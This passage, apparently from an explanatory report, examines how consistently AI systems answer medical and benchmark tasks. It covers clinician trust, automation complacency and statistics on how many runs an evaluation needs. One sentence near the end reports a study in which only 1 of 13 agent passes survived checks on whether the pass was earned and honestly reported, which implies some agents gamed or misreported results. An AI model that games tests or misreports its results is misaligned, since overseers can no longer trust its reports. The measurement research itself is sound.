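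A system has more chances to change its answer in five runs than in three. With three runs, the figure for the hospital dilemmas would be about 63%, still the lowest in the table.

Chatbots' answers to medical questions may be slightly less consistent when experts disagree. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) tested reproducibility across users by having three people, each using a separate device, ask five chatbots the same nine questions about bone stress injuries. Two reviewers rated how well the three answers matched, from 1 (inconsistent) to 3 (nearly identical). ChatGPT-5 had the highest average, 2.56, and Microsoft Copilot the lowest, 1.89. Questions on which experts had failed to reach a consensus averaged 2.03, compared with 2.30 for the others, but this gap is weak evidence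 because there were only three such questions.

Consistency also depends on the model. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* examined treatment decisions for real heart patients. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 recommended the same treatment for the same patient over ten runs, while smaller models such as BioGPT tended to give contradictory recommendations.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

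Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against sending the man with the worsening kidney test home all five times because it misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury, so its perfect consistency score reflects a repeated mistake. OpenEvidence gave the same recommendation every time on each of the four dilemmas, in short, confident answers. But when asked about restarting the blood thinner, where the six systems split three to three, it was the only one that didn't mention the patient's stroke risk.

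Shyr and colleagues looked for a link between consistency and accuracy on a much larger scale. They used 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a programme for patients with rare conditions that other doctors have often failed to identify. They ran ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B 100 times on every question and case with each of five prompts, which produced 912,000 responses.

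Their framework has two kinds of score. For the first, a separate model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers calculate the similarity of every pair of responses, from −1 to 1, then average the results and rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. To measure repeatability, they compare the 100 responses to one prompt with each other. To measure reproducibility, they average the responses to each of the five prompts and compare those five averages.

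The second kind of score uses the model's token probabilities. It is close to 1 when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step, and 0 when the model spreads the probability evenly over its top 30 candidates. For repeatability, the researchers average this score over the 100 runs. The average measures how spread out the probabilities are as the model writes, which is related to whether its answers agree but isn't the same thing.

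Neither score evaluates the diagnosis itself, so two long responses about the same symptoms and tests can be rated very similar even if they end with different diagnoses. Llama 3.2-1B, by far the smallest of the three models, had the highest reproducibility of meaning on both sets of cases, but this is little evidence of diagnostic skill.

The comparison with accuracy covered only ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions. With four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between the cases the model got right and those it got wrong. With the fifth, which asked it to reason from associations between symptoms, signs and test results, the second kind of repeatability score was higher for the cases it got right. The right and wrong marks came from doctors' reviews of ChatGPT-4's answers in an earlier study, not from reviews of the 100 new responses. This comparison is too indirect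 to establish that consistency and accuracy are unrelated. A better test would record the diagnosis in every run and check whether the model was right more often on cases where its diagnoses were unanimous.

### The worst of ten answers

Wang and colleagues used worst-at-k, the expected lowest of k scores, to measure how bad the answers get. They sampled ten answers per case from models running at a temperature of 1.0.

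MedGPT, a specialised medical model, scored highest at every k, but its score still fell by about a third by k = 10. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for small k and about 0.4 at k = 10, while OpenAI's o3 was already near 0.4 at k = 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B each lost about two thirds of their score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished below 0.1, but it had scored under 0.4 on all 30 criteria in the main test, so its low final score mostly reflects poor answers throughout. Such low scores on every criterion may also point to a problem with how the researchers ran the model. They tested all six models in May and June 2025, and the models are now old.

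The paper discloses that nine of its authors work for Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT. Medlinker employees helped write the questions, run the experiment and analyse the results, so someone without a stake in the outcome needs to confirm MedGPT's lead. The general finding, that the worst of ten answers is much worse than a typical one, doesn't depend on which model ranked first.

The size of the falls depends on the grader, DeepSeek-R1, which was also one of the six models tested. The researchers compared its verdicts on 411 cancer-care criteria with those of five oncologists, using a measure on which random guessing scores about 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.601, close to the 0.625 that the oncologists averaged when compared with one another, but neither score is far above guessing. Since one harsh grade can set the minimum, some of the fall probably comes from grading. Having DeepSeek-R1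 grade the same answer ten times would show how much.

### When the graders disagree

Doctors reading the same AI answer often disagree about whether it is good. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion, such as one on emergency referrals. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and nearly every case had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

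That figure measures disagreement between physicians, not variation in an AI system's answers, because the answer in each case was fixed. Such disagreement could easily make a repeated test misleading. If a system gave the same answer twice, word for word, and a different physician graded each copy, its result on criteria like these would appear to change about 22% of the time. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two people guessing at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by guessing.

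Differences in how strict physicians are account for little of this variation. Which physician graded the case explained 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% reflects the particular case and chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't distinguish disagreement between physicians from inconsistency in a single physician's grading.

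Missing information was one of the few things that helped predict when physicians would disagree, though it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the question lacked context or used ambiguous wording. When the only uncertainty was that the medical question had no settled answer, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Landon and colleagues suggest that missing context also makes models' answers vary. Their prompts were only a few lines long, and they think a fuller patient record might have made the answers more consistent, but they didn't test this.

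Graders seem to have particular trouble agreeing on harm. In a study by Gandini and colleagues, five experts rated chatbot answers. They agreed closely on accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.84 out of 1, but the coefficient was only 0.29 for whether an answer could do harm. This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants to report how bad a system's worst answers are.

### How much doctors vary

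AI systems should be compared with real doctors, whose decisions vary. In a review, Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) write that clinicians have treated the same condition in very different ways for over fifty years, despite efforts to standardise care. They add that AI seemed to offer a solution because an algorithm was expected to give the same answer every time.

Borgohain and Mariathas collect figures from earlier research on diagnostic agreement among doctors. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance, but only 48% for atypia, a borderline finding between healthy tissue and cancer. In trials of psychiatric diagnosis, agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28. Radiologists disagree in about 30–40% of readings.

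All of these describe differences between doctors, so the matching comparison for AI is between different models. Landon and colleagues tested six systems. If each system's majority answer counts as its recommendation, two different systems agreed in 29 of 60 comparisons, or 48%. In a post for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the researchers say they were not entirely surprised by this, because six clinicians would probably disagree as well, but were more surprised that the same model gave conflicting answers.

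Doctors can also be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same biopsies twice, and for atypia they gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. That is lower than the 75% agreement between two runs in the hospital dilemmas, but it doesn't show that the models are more consistent, because the pathologists were interpreting images and had more than two diagnoses to choose from, while the models were answering a yes-or-no question about a few lines of text. Landon and colleagues didn't put their dilemmas to doctors, so their study can't show whether doctors or models would have varied more.

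Clinicians and AI systems also differ in ways that no agreement score measures. Shyr and colleagues point out that clinicians can explain their reasoning and put a difference of opinion in context. A doctor who decides on Monday to withhold a drug will usually remember why on Tuesday, but a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier reasoning. But running a model again costs almost nothing, so a hospital can detect inconsistency far more easily in an AI system than in a doctor.

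### How many studies ask only once

Only one field has a published count of the studies that tested whether an AI system gives the same response to a repeated query. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that compared AI recommendations with those of tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists decide on cancer treatment, and found that only 9 had run this test. Just 3 fully reported settings such as the temperature, so other researchers would struggle to repeat most of the work under the same conditions.

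The studies that repeated their queries got very different results. In one with 362 breast cancer patients, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while in another on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The patients and methods also differed, so this doesn't establish that Claude was more consistent than ChatGPT.

Some research that appears to measure stability also relies on single answers. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, by Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, reports the variance and lowest score of 11 models over 690 medical scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. The response count works out to one per model per scenario, so readers can't tell whether the model would fail consistently if that scenario were repeated.

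Even researchers who repeat questions tend to repeat only some of them. Wang and colleagues asked 60 of their 2,069 questions ten times each, and Ma and colleagues repeated 24 of their 80 cases. Someone also has to judge whether a changed answer would matter to the patient, but only 4 of the 31 tumour-board studies systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically significant ones.

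## Why do clinicians distrust tools whose results vary?

A doctor who asks an AI tool a question once can't tell from the answer whether a second run would have agreed. If some of the tool's answers are wrong and she can't tell which, she has to check them all, which takes up time the tool was often meant to save. This explanation of distrust assumes very little about doctors' psychology.

### What it costs to check 100 notes

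Suppose a tool drafts notes for 100 appointments, and 10 of the drafts contain a serious error. Each draft saves the doctor 5 minutes of typing but takes 4 minutes to check properly.

Consider a doctor who signs 100 notes written by an AI tool, with ten errors among them. If the tool is predictable, all ten errors are in the 20 notes that record a change of medication. The doctor can spot those notes at a glance, so she checks them and signs the other 80. If the tool is unpredictable, the errors could be anywhere, so she checks all 100.

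| | Predictable tool | Unpredictable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an error | 10 | 10 |
| Typing time saved | 500 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Notes to check | 20 | 100 |
| Checking time | 80 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Net time saved | 420 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Checking time per error found | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |

Correcting the errors takes equally long with either tool, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The net saving per note is

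s − f × c

where s is the typing time saved, f is the share of notes that need checking and c is the time per check. The unpredictable tool stops saving time once a check takes more than 5 minutes. The predictable tool would still break even at 25 minutes per check.

Better accuracy helps the doctor only if it persuades her to stop checking. If the unpredictable tool made one error in 100 notes instead of ten, she still wouldn't know which note to open, and checking them all would still take 400 minutes. She would spend nearly seven hours to catch one error, compared with 40 minutes per error when there were ten. Checking is still worthwhile if a missed error would do more harm than losing that much of her time, and a wrong dose of a blood thinner could easily do so.

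The doctor in this example needs to be able to recognise the risky notes, whether or not the tool is repeatable. The predictable tool gets medication changes wrong half the time, and a second run might get a different half wrong, but this doesn't matter to her because she checks all 20 anyway. If the tool made the same ten errors on every run, that would save her no checking unless she could recognise them in advance, which she couldn't do with the steady system's failures. Variation between runs is a good reason for distrust only to the extent that it makes errors harder to foresee.

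Variation can even help the doctor find errors. If the unpredictable tool's errors are independent from run to run, she could have it draft every note twice. At least one draft would be wrong for about 19 notes in 100 (1 − 0.9²), and both would be wrong for only one. Checking only the notes whose drafts disagreed on a medical fact would take about 75 minutes and miss at most one error, on average. A tool that repeated its errors exactly would produce no disagreements to check. But the wording of two drafts nearly always differs, so a person or program has to compare their content. And if some notes are harder than others, more errors will appear in both drafts.

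Checking a tool's output is extra work only if staff wouldn't have done the same check anyway. Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, interviewed 15 people with a stake in AI for detecting misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. They argue that hospitals should build such a tool into the safeguards staff already follow instead of treating it as a separate system to verify. If someone has to look at the X-ray anyway, an unpredictable tool adds no checking time, although it doesn't save any either.

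### Can people learn where a tool fails?

The predictable tool saves 420 minutes only if the doctor has learned that medication changes are the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn which cases an AI gets wrong, using a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommends whether to class it as defective. A player who accepts the recommendation earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong. The player can also press a button that gives the right answer but pays nothing. Players cannot judge the objects themselves, so they can do well only by learning when Marvin makes mistakes.

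The payoffs show how much that knowledge is worth. Suppose Marvin is right about 80% of objects. If its errors could be anywhere, a player who always accepts can expect

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object

which is no better than ignoring Marvin completely. If all the errors are on small circles, a player who knows this accepts everything else and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object, from an AI with exactly the same accuracy.

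Players did learn, and they earned more when one simple rule (such as "red and square") described the errors than when it took two. Bansal and colleagues also conclude that people understand an AI's errors better when the rule has no exceptions. This qualifies the point about medication notes. A doctor who already knows that those notes are risky loses nothing if the tool sometimes gets them right, but the exceptions make the risk harder to discover.

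Players made mistakes while learning the rule. One player, whose Marvin failed on every small circle, at first learned to override it only on small red circles and kept accepting its wrong answers about small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes before about round 45. In a clinic, those mistakes would involve patients, and a doctor seldom finds out within seconds that an answer was wrong. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, to remove people who weren't really trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

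Other experiments suggest that an odd pattern of errors, such as mistakes on easy tasks, doesn't put people off by itself. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people used an AI to generate diagrams, with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. They used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard tasks.

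The order of errors seems to matter more. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in an image, with advice from an automated tool, across 300 trials. The tool's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. If the changes mirrored each other, average reliability was the same for both groups. Trust fell in both, including the group whose tool was improving. It rose when the tool started at 70% and improved from there.

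Trust in an unpredictable tool could therefore depend partly on luck. If 200 doctors each try a tool that is right 90% of the time, about 20 will see it fail on their first case. Those 20 would not necessarily give up on it, because one failure is much milder than the long run of bad advice in the experiment.

None of these three experiments involved clinical work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on teams of people and AI, notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors.

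### What clinicians have told researchers

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, at one US health system in early 2025. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The other 53% included clinicians who gave a neutral answer, which was the median on the five-point scale. Only 22 had used AI in their clinical work, so most were rating AI in general rather than a tool they knew.

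The survey had no question about whether clinicians had seen a tool give different answers to the same question. The closest item suggests the opposite, since 54% agreed that AI *reduces* variability in decisions.

A larger share, 79%, said that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust. One possible reason is that doctors can check an output faster when they can see what it is based on. If a check took 1 minute instead of 4, the unpredictable note-drafting tool would save 400 minutes instead of 100. The predictable tool would then save 480, so good explanations could close most of the gap even if the errors remained just as unpredictable.

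Trust also depended on how ill the patient was. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% of the clinicians would trust an AI's recommendation, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one. Clinicians who thought the AI equally accurate in all three cases would probably still answer this way, because a missed error does more damage to a sicker patient. The clinicians surveyed may also have thought the AI less accurate for complicated patients, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

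In interviews for the same study, a nurse said, "I only trust AI 50%. I still go through the reasoning myself." Someone who works this way checks all 100 notes. A nurse practitioner said that software that listens to appointments can save time by summarising notes, but the study didn't measure how much of the time saved clinicians spend checking the summaries.

For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists, urologists and radiation oncologists in Belgium. Reproducibility was one of the measures these physicians wanted to use to judge AI, along with accuracy, error rates and false positives, but the interviews don't show how much weight they would give it.

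One of the radiologists had a more specific complaint: "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A physician who is unsure can say so or offer several possibilities. If a tool marked its doubtful answers, doctors would know which cases to check, even if its errors had nothing else in common. This works only if the marked answers are mainly the wrong ones. Another radiologist expected AI to highlight probably every cancer, along with many things that aren't cancer. If that's true, the errors are all false positives, and a doctor needs to check only what the software has highlighted.

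### Doctors who wouldn't skip the normal images

Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, interviewed seven Danish ophthalmologists and watched three of them at work. The doctors were screening people with diabetes for retinal damage, using an AI system that marks each image green, yellow or red according to how many lesions it finds. They could have skipped most of the work if they could have trusted the green labels.

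The doctors still checked the images that the system had labelled green. One said that the system "does not perform well enough for me to ignore the green images". It sometimes missed lesions, and more often it marked harmless pigment as a lesion. Another doctor recalled a green-labelled image that showed a large tumour.

The system missed the tumour because its developers never trained it to find tumours. This failure is known and consistent rather than random, but the doctor still has to check every image because any of them could show a tumour. Knowing about a weakness saves checking time only when a clinician can pick out the risky cases before checking them, as with a change of medication, which is easy to see in a list of appointments.

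The ophthalmologists were less cautious in practice than some of their statements suggested. When all of a patient's images were green, they spent roughly 5 seconds on each instead of 15, which reduces the total for ten images from two and a half minutes to 50 seconds. The doctor who wouldn't ignore green images also told the researchers that he went through them quickly when they were all green, and he wasn't sure what determined each colour. The study didn't measure whether doctors missed anything by reading faster.

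### Losing trust after one absurd answer

An obviously absurd answer can apparently destroy trust much faster than an ordinary mistake. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in China who treat kidney disease or look after pregnant women. AICare predicts a patient's risk, shows which measurements the prediction depends on and writes a short recommendation. The researchers conclude that illogical outputs cause "immediate, catastrophic drops in trust".

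In one case, AICare's text flagged a digestive disease although the patient's record showed a zero for it. One chief physician said, "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it." But an unexpected answer could be helpful if it made medical sense. One doctor, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said the system had opened up her thinking by emphasising sodium and a hormone instead.

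The reports of catastrophic drops in trust come from interviews with clinicians. Nobody measured trust before and after an absurd answer, and the average trust rating was 5.18 out of 7, fairly high for a system that had given some absurd answers. Still, the reaction is sensible. A doctor who catches a tool reporting a disease that the record rules out has learned that it can fail on easy cases, so she can no longer assume it's safe to skip checking them. In the note-drafting example, one such error could move her from checking 20 notes to checking 100.

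None of these four studies showed clinicians a tool that gave different answers to the same question and then measured the effect on their trust. The claim that variation between runs makes clinicians distrust AI therefore rests on interviews, surveys and inference. The inference is strong where errors are hard to spot and do serious harm, but much weaker for a doctor who has asked a tool each question only once, because she may not know that its answers vary.

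### When steady reliability made people miss more failures

An aviation experiment complicates the idea that people work better with consistent tools. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults operated a simplified flight simulator. They steered with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level by hand, while an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected any faults. When the system missed a fault, the person had to notice it and press a key within ten seconds.

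Every ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant-reliability group, the automation caught 14 faults in every block for half of the participants and 9 in every block for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9. The automation's consistency therefore differed between the groups, but it caught 71.9% of faults on average in both.

In the first ten minutes, the groups didn't differ significantly in how many of the faults missed by the automation they noticed. After that, the group with variable automation noticed significantly more. Its detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

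The researchers think that people who use an unchanging device settle on a view of it early and stop paying close attention. The results don't fit the simpler explanation that the variable group had more practice at catching faults. People whose automation caught only 9 faults per block had seven chances to step in, and they did no better than people who had two.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

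So the effect depends on having other things to do. Participants in the 1992 experiment were told to focus on steering and fuel, although they were warned that the automation wasn't completely reliable. A doctor approving AI-drafted notes between patients is in a similar position, while a reviewer who does nothing else all morning is closer to the condition in which people caught nearly everything. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later research, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it.

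"Constant" here describes only the automation's rate of failure. The faults it missed came at unpredictable moments on any of the four gauges, so the constant automation resembles the unpredictable note-drafting tool more than the predictable one. The experiment undermines the worked example's assumption that a doctor who ought to check all 100 notes will keep doing so carefully, but it doesn't show that knowing where a tool fails is harmful.

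The results from Parasuraman and colleagues don't show that hospitals should want tools whose quality fluctuates. If automation catches 71.9% of faults and a person notices 80% of the rest, together they catch about 94%. Automation that caught 95% by itself would do slightly better with nobody watching. The study also measured how many failures people detected, not how much they trusted the automation, so excessive trust is an interpretation of the results.

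### Felt trust and warranted trust

*Felt trust* is how willing someone is to rely on a tool. *Warranted trust* is how far the tool's record on similar cases justifies relying on it. Questionnaires measure only felt trust, which can be high when warranted trust is low, or low when it is high.

In the AICare study, clinicians were significantly more confident in their own assessments with the system than without it (3.71 against 3.29 on a five-point scale), but the results can't show whether that added confidence was justified. Zhu and colleagues could score accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, who were right 72.5% of the time with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. AICare's own predictions were right in 8 of 10 test cases. Calling every patient low-risk would have been right in seven, because seven of the ten didn't have the bad outcome.

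Senior clinicians examined the system more closely than junior ones did, inspecting points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, against 0.6 for the juniors. With AICare, the seniors' accuracy rose and the juniors' fell, but that comparison included only five seniors and three juniors, too few to justify more than a larger study.

Consistency can lead clinicians to trust a tool more than they should. In the earlier example, the predictable note-drafting tool might make only eight of its ten errors in the medication notes and the other two in the 80 notes that the doctor signs without checking. If she catches 90% of the errors in the notes she checks, she misses an average of 2.8 errors per 100 notes. She distrusts every note from the unpredictable tool, so she checks them all and misses only one error on average. The tool she trusts less then leaves her with safer records. But if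 checking 100 notes in a row tires her so much that she catches only 70% of errors, she misses three, slightly more than with the predictable tool.

Her experience won't correct this, because she never reads the notes that contain the errors. She could check ten of the 80 at random, but that would take 40 minutes and have only about a 24% chance of finding either error. A software update could also move the errors to a new category without anyone telling her.

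People who use a tool may also start making its consistent mistakes themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warning people about an AI's errors made them less likely to acquire its biases. The 2010 review, however, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from relying too heavily on automated advice. Both could be right, since a warning can reduce the problem without removing it.

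A more dependable protection is to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has reached her own. Bach and colleagues built a prototype that did this and showed it to six ophthalmologists. Three firmly believed it would improve their accuracy, and the other three thought their diagnoses couldn't get much more accurate. But the doctor then has to examine every image as if there were no AI, which takes 15 seconds per image instead of the 5 it took with the green labels. One chief physician called it the optimal way to work, "if I had all the time in the world".

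## How many runs does a trustworthy estimate need?

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. A team that wants to measure a system's average score more precisely should usually add tasks instead of repeating the ones it has. The team has to repeat tasks to find out whether the system succeeds every time, and it needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand.

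### More tasks or more runs per task?

Suppose a team draws m tasks at random from a larger population and runs a system n times on each. The variance of the average score is

Var(average score) = between-task variance / m + within-task variance / (m × n)

The first term accounts for the chance that the team drew unusually easy or hard tasks, and the second for the chance that the system had lucky or unlucky runs. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the second term. The square root of the total is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

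Sediqin and colleagues report a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 professional tasks, scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit. The standard error is √(0.183/87), or 0.046, with one run per task and √(0.151/87), or 0.042, with five. The table compares other designs with the same variances.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error | Measures consistency? |
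|---|---|---|---|
| 87 tasks, 1 run each | 87 | 0.046 | No |
| 87 tasks, 5 runs each | 435 | 0.042 | Yes |
| 87 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 0.041 | Yes |
| 218 tasks, 2 runs each | 436 | 0.027 | Roughly |
| 435 tasks, 1 run each | 435 | 0.021 | No |

Five times as many runs cut the standard error by only 9%, while five times as many tasks would more than halve it, because most of the variance lies between tasks. The erratic system from earlier has no between-task variance, so five runs of 100 tasks would estimate its average as precisely as one run of 500 tasks.

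Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same trade-off for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. About 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs, so there was little variation between runs to average out. The team set the temperature to 0.3 where it could, and repetition would probably help more at a higher temperature.

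New tasks can be expensive, though, because someone has to write them and work out the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per task that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget:

n = √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a run)]

With the variances for Sonnet, it is worth running each task about five times if a task costs 100 times as much as a run, and about twice if it costs ten times as much.

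That formula applies only to the average. Measuring consistency takes at least two runs per task. With two runs, half the share of tasks on which they disagree estimates the within-task variance. For example, if 16 out of 100 tasks give one success and one failure, the estimate is 0.08.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, but such a pilot gives only a rough estimate of how much repetition could reduce the variance. In their data, the largest possible reduction was a factor of 1.34 at the median, and estimates of this factor from two-run pilots on half the problems were off by about 0.26 on average.

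It takes many more runs to learn which tasks a system can be trusted with. A system with a 0.8 probability of success on a task will succeed in all five of five runs about a third of the time. Five runs on each of several hundred tasks can therefore give a good estimate of pass^5 without showing which of the tasks it passed every time it can do reliably.

### The same tasks or new ones?

The variance formula applies to a claim about future tasks, of which the tested ones are a sample. For a claim about the tested tasks only, the first term disappears:

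Var(average score) = within-task variance / (m × n)

With five runs, the standard error of Sonnet's average is 0.042 when estimating performance on new tasks of the same kind, but only 0.0096 when estimating performance on these 87 tasks. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the average is uncertain by about 8 percentage points for new tasks and about 2 for these 87.

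People often calculate a third interval by mistake. They pool all the runs and treat them as independent, as if 99 problems with five runs each were 495 different problems. Zhou and colleagues calculated all three intervals for GPT-4.1, which averaged 59.6% in the programming test.

| Claim | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's average on these 99 problems | 4.1 points |
| Its average on new problems | 18.2 points |
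| Pooled interval, wrong for both | 8.6 points |

The pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be for estimating the average on the same problems, and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. In simulations with data resembling three of the models, it contained the true average for new problems only 60–72% of the time, instead of 95%.

A hospital that wants to know how a system will do on next year's patients needs the wide interval. The narrow one is right for a company that only wants to know how well its system does on a fixed set of test cases it maintains. Even the wide interval is too optimistic if the test cases differ from the ones the system will encounter in use. Zhou and colleagues describe their interval for new problems as an idealisation because they used the most recent public problems on a programming website rather than a random sample.

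### Intervals for a single success rate

The usual textbook interval for a success rate is the normal approximation,

r ± 1.96 × √[r(1 − r)/n]

where r is the observed rate in n runs. It breaks down when n is small or r is near 0 or 1. If a system succeeds in 30 runs out of 30, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 30 runs had proved that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals of this type usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on small, specialised benchmarks. They consider the approximation acceptable with thousands of examples, and advise against it with fewer than a few hundred.

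The formula goes wrong because it uses the observed rate to calculate how much the rate could vary. The *Wilson interval* instead considers every possible success probability p and keeps those for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, calculating the standard error from p itself. This gives

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities. It excludes a value of p only if that value would give a probability below 2.5% to a result at least as high as the observed one, or to a result at least as low. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time for every p and n, but it is usually wider than Wilson's interval. Wilson's interval contains the true value about 95% of the time on average, but the rate can be lower than 95% for some values of p.

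| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 13 | −6.8% to 22.2% | 1.4% to 33.3% | 0.2% to 36.0% |
| 7 of 10 | 41.6% to 98.4% | 39.7% to 89.2% | 34.8% to 93.3% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% |

The first row is a real result from Sediqin and colleagues, who checked whether agents had earned their passing scores, reported them honestly and could repeat them. Only 1 of 13 passes by Gemini 3.6 Flash survived every check. A confidence interval based on the normal approximation would have included negative survival rates.

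Both better intervals need independent results that are either successes or failures. They work for repeated runs of one task, for single runs of many randomly drawn tasks, or for the number of tasks on which all n runs succeeded. They don't work for the pooled results of running each of 99 problems five times.

### How many runs without a failure?

In high-stakes work, a team may want to show that a system's failure rate is below some limit. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − f)^N. The team needs an N large enough that a system at the limit would get through with a probability of at most 5%:

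N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Conversely, 100 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3%. Even if the repeated test by Shyr and colleagues had produced 100 correct diagnoses in a row, the error rate could still have been as high as one in 34.

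These limits are one-sided because the team only wants to rule out high failure rates. For 30 successes in 30 runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 11.6% because it applies only half of its 5% error probability to the upper limit.

The team has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure, it will eventually get 299 clean runs even from a system that fails far too often. It can instead plan to allow one failure, but then it needs 473 runs to show a failure rate of at most 1%.

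A system's failure rate has to be far below the limit for the system to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails an average of once in 200 runs is well within a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. At one failure in 1,000 runs, the chance is only 74%. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a system's failure rate is above the limit.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and representative of real use, and both assumptions are easy to violate. If a system always fails on 5% of tasks and never fails on the rest, a team that tests it on 30 randomly drawn tasks, ten times each, has a 21% chance of drawing none of the tasks that the system fails. The team would then see 300 successes in 300 runs and conclude that the failure rate is at most 1%, when it is 5%. With 300 different randomly drawn tasks, each run once, the chance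 of seeing no failures would be about one in five million. To support a claim about future tasks, each of the 299 runs should therefore use a different task.

Runs can also be linked in ways the team can't see. Zhou and colleagues warn that their variance model would be wrong if a provider stored and reused answers, or if its service changed during the test, and they had no way of detecting most such problems. If a provider returned the same stored answer 299 times, those results would count as only one run. Adding runs on tidy test cases also can't show how often a system fails on messy ones.

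### Reliability over longer series of runs

A hospital might test a system ten times on one kind of case and then use it a thousand times on the same kind. Ten runs are too few to predict how it will do over a thousand, because they can't distinguish a success probability of 1 from one of 0.999. A system with a success probability of 0.999 has a 99% chance of completing ten runs without a failure, but only a 37% chance of completing a thousand.

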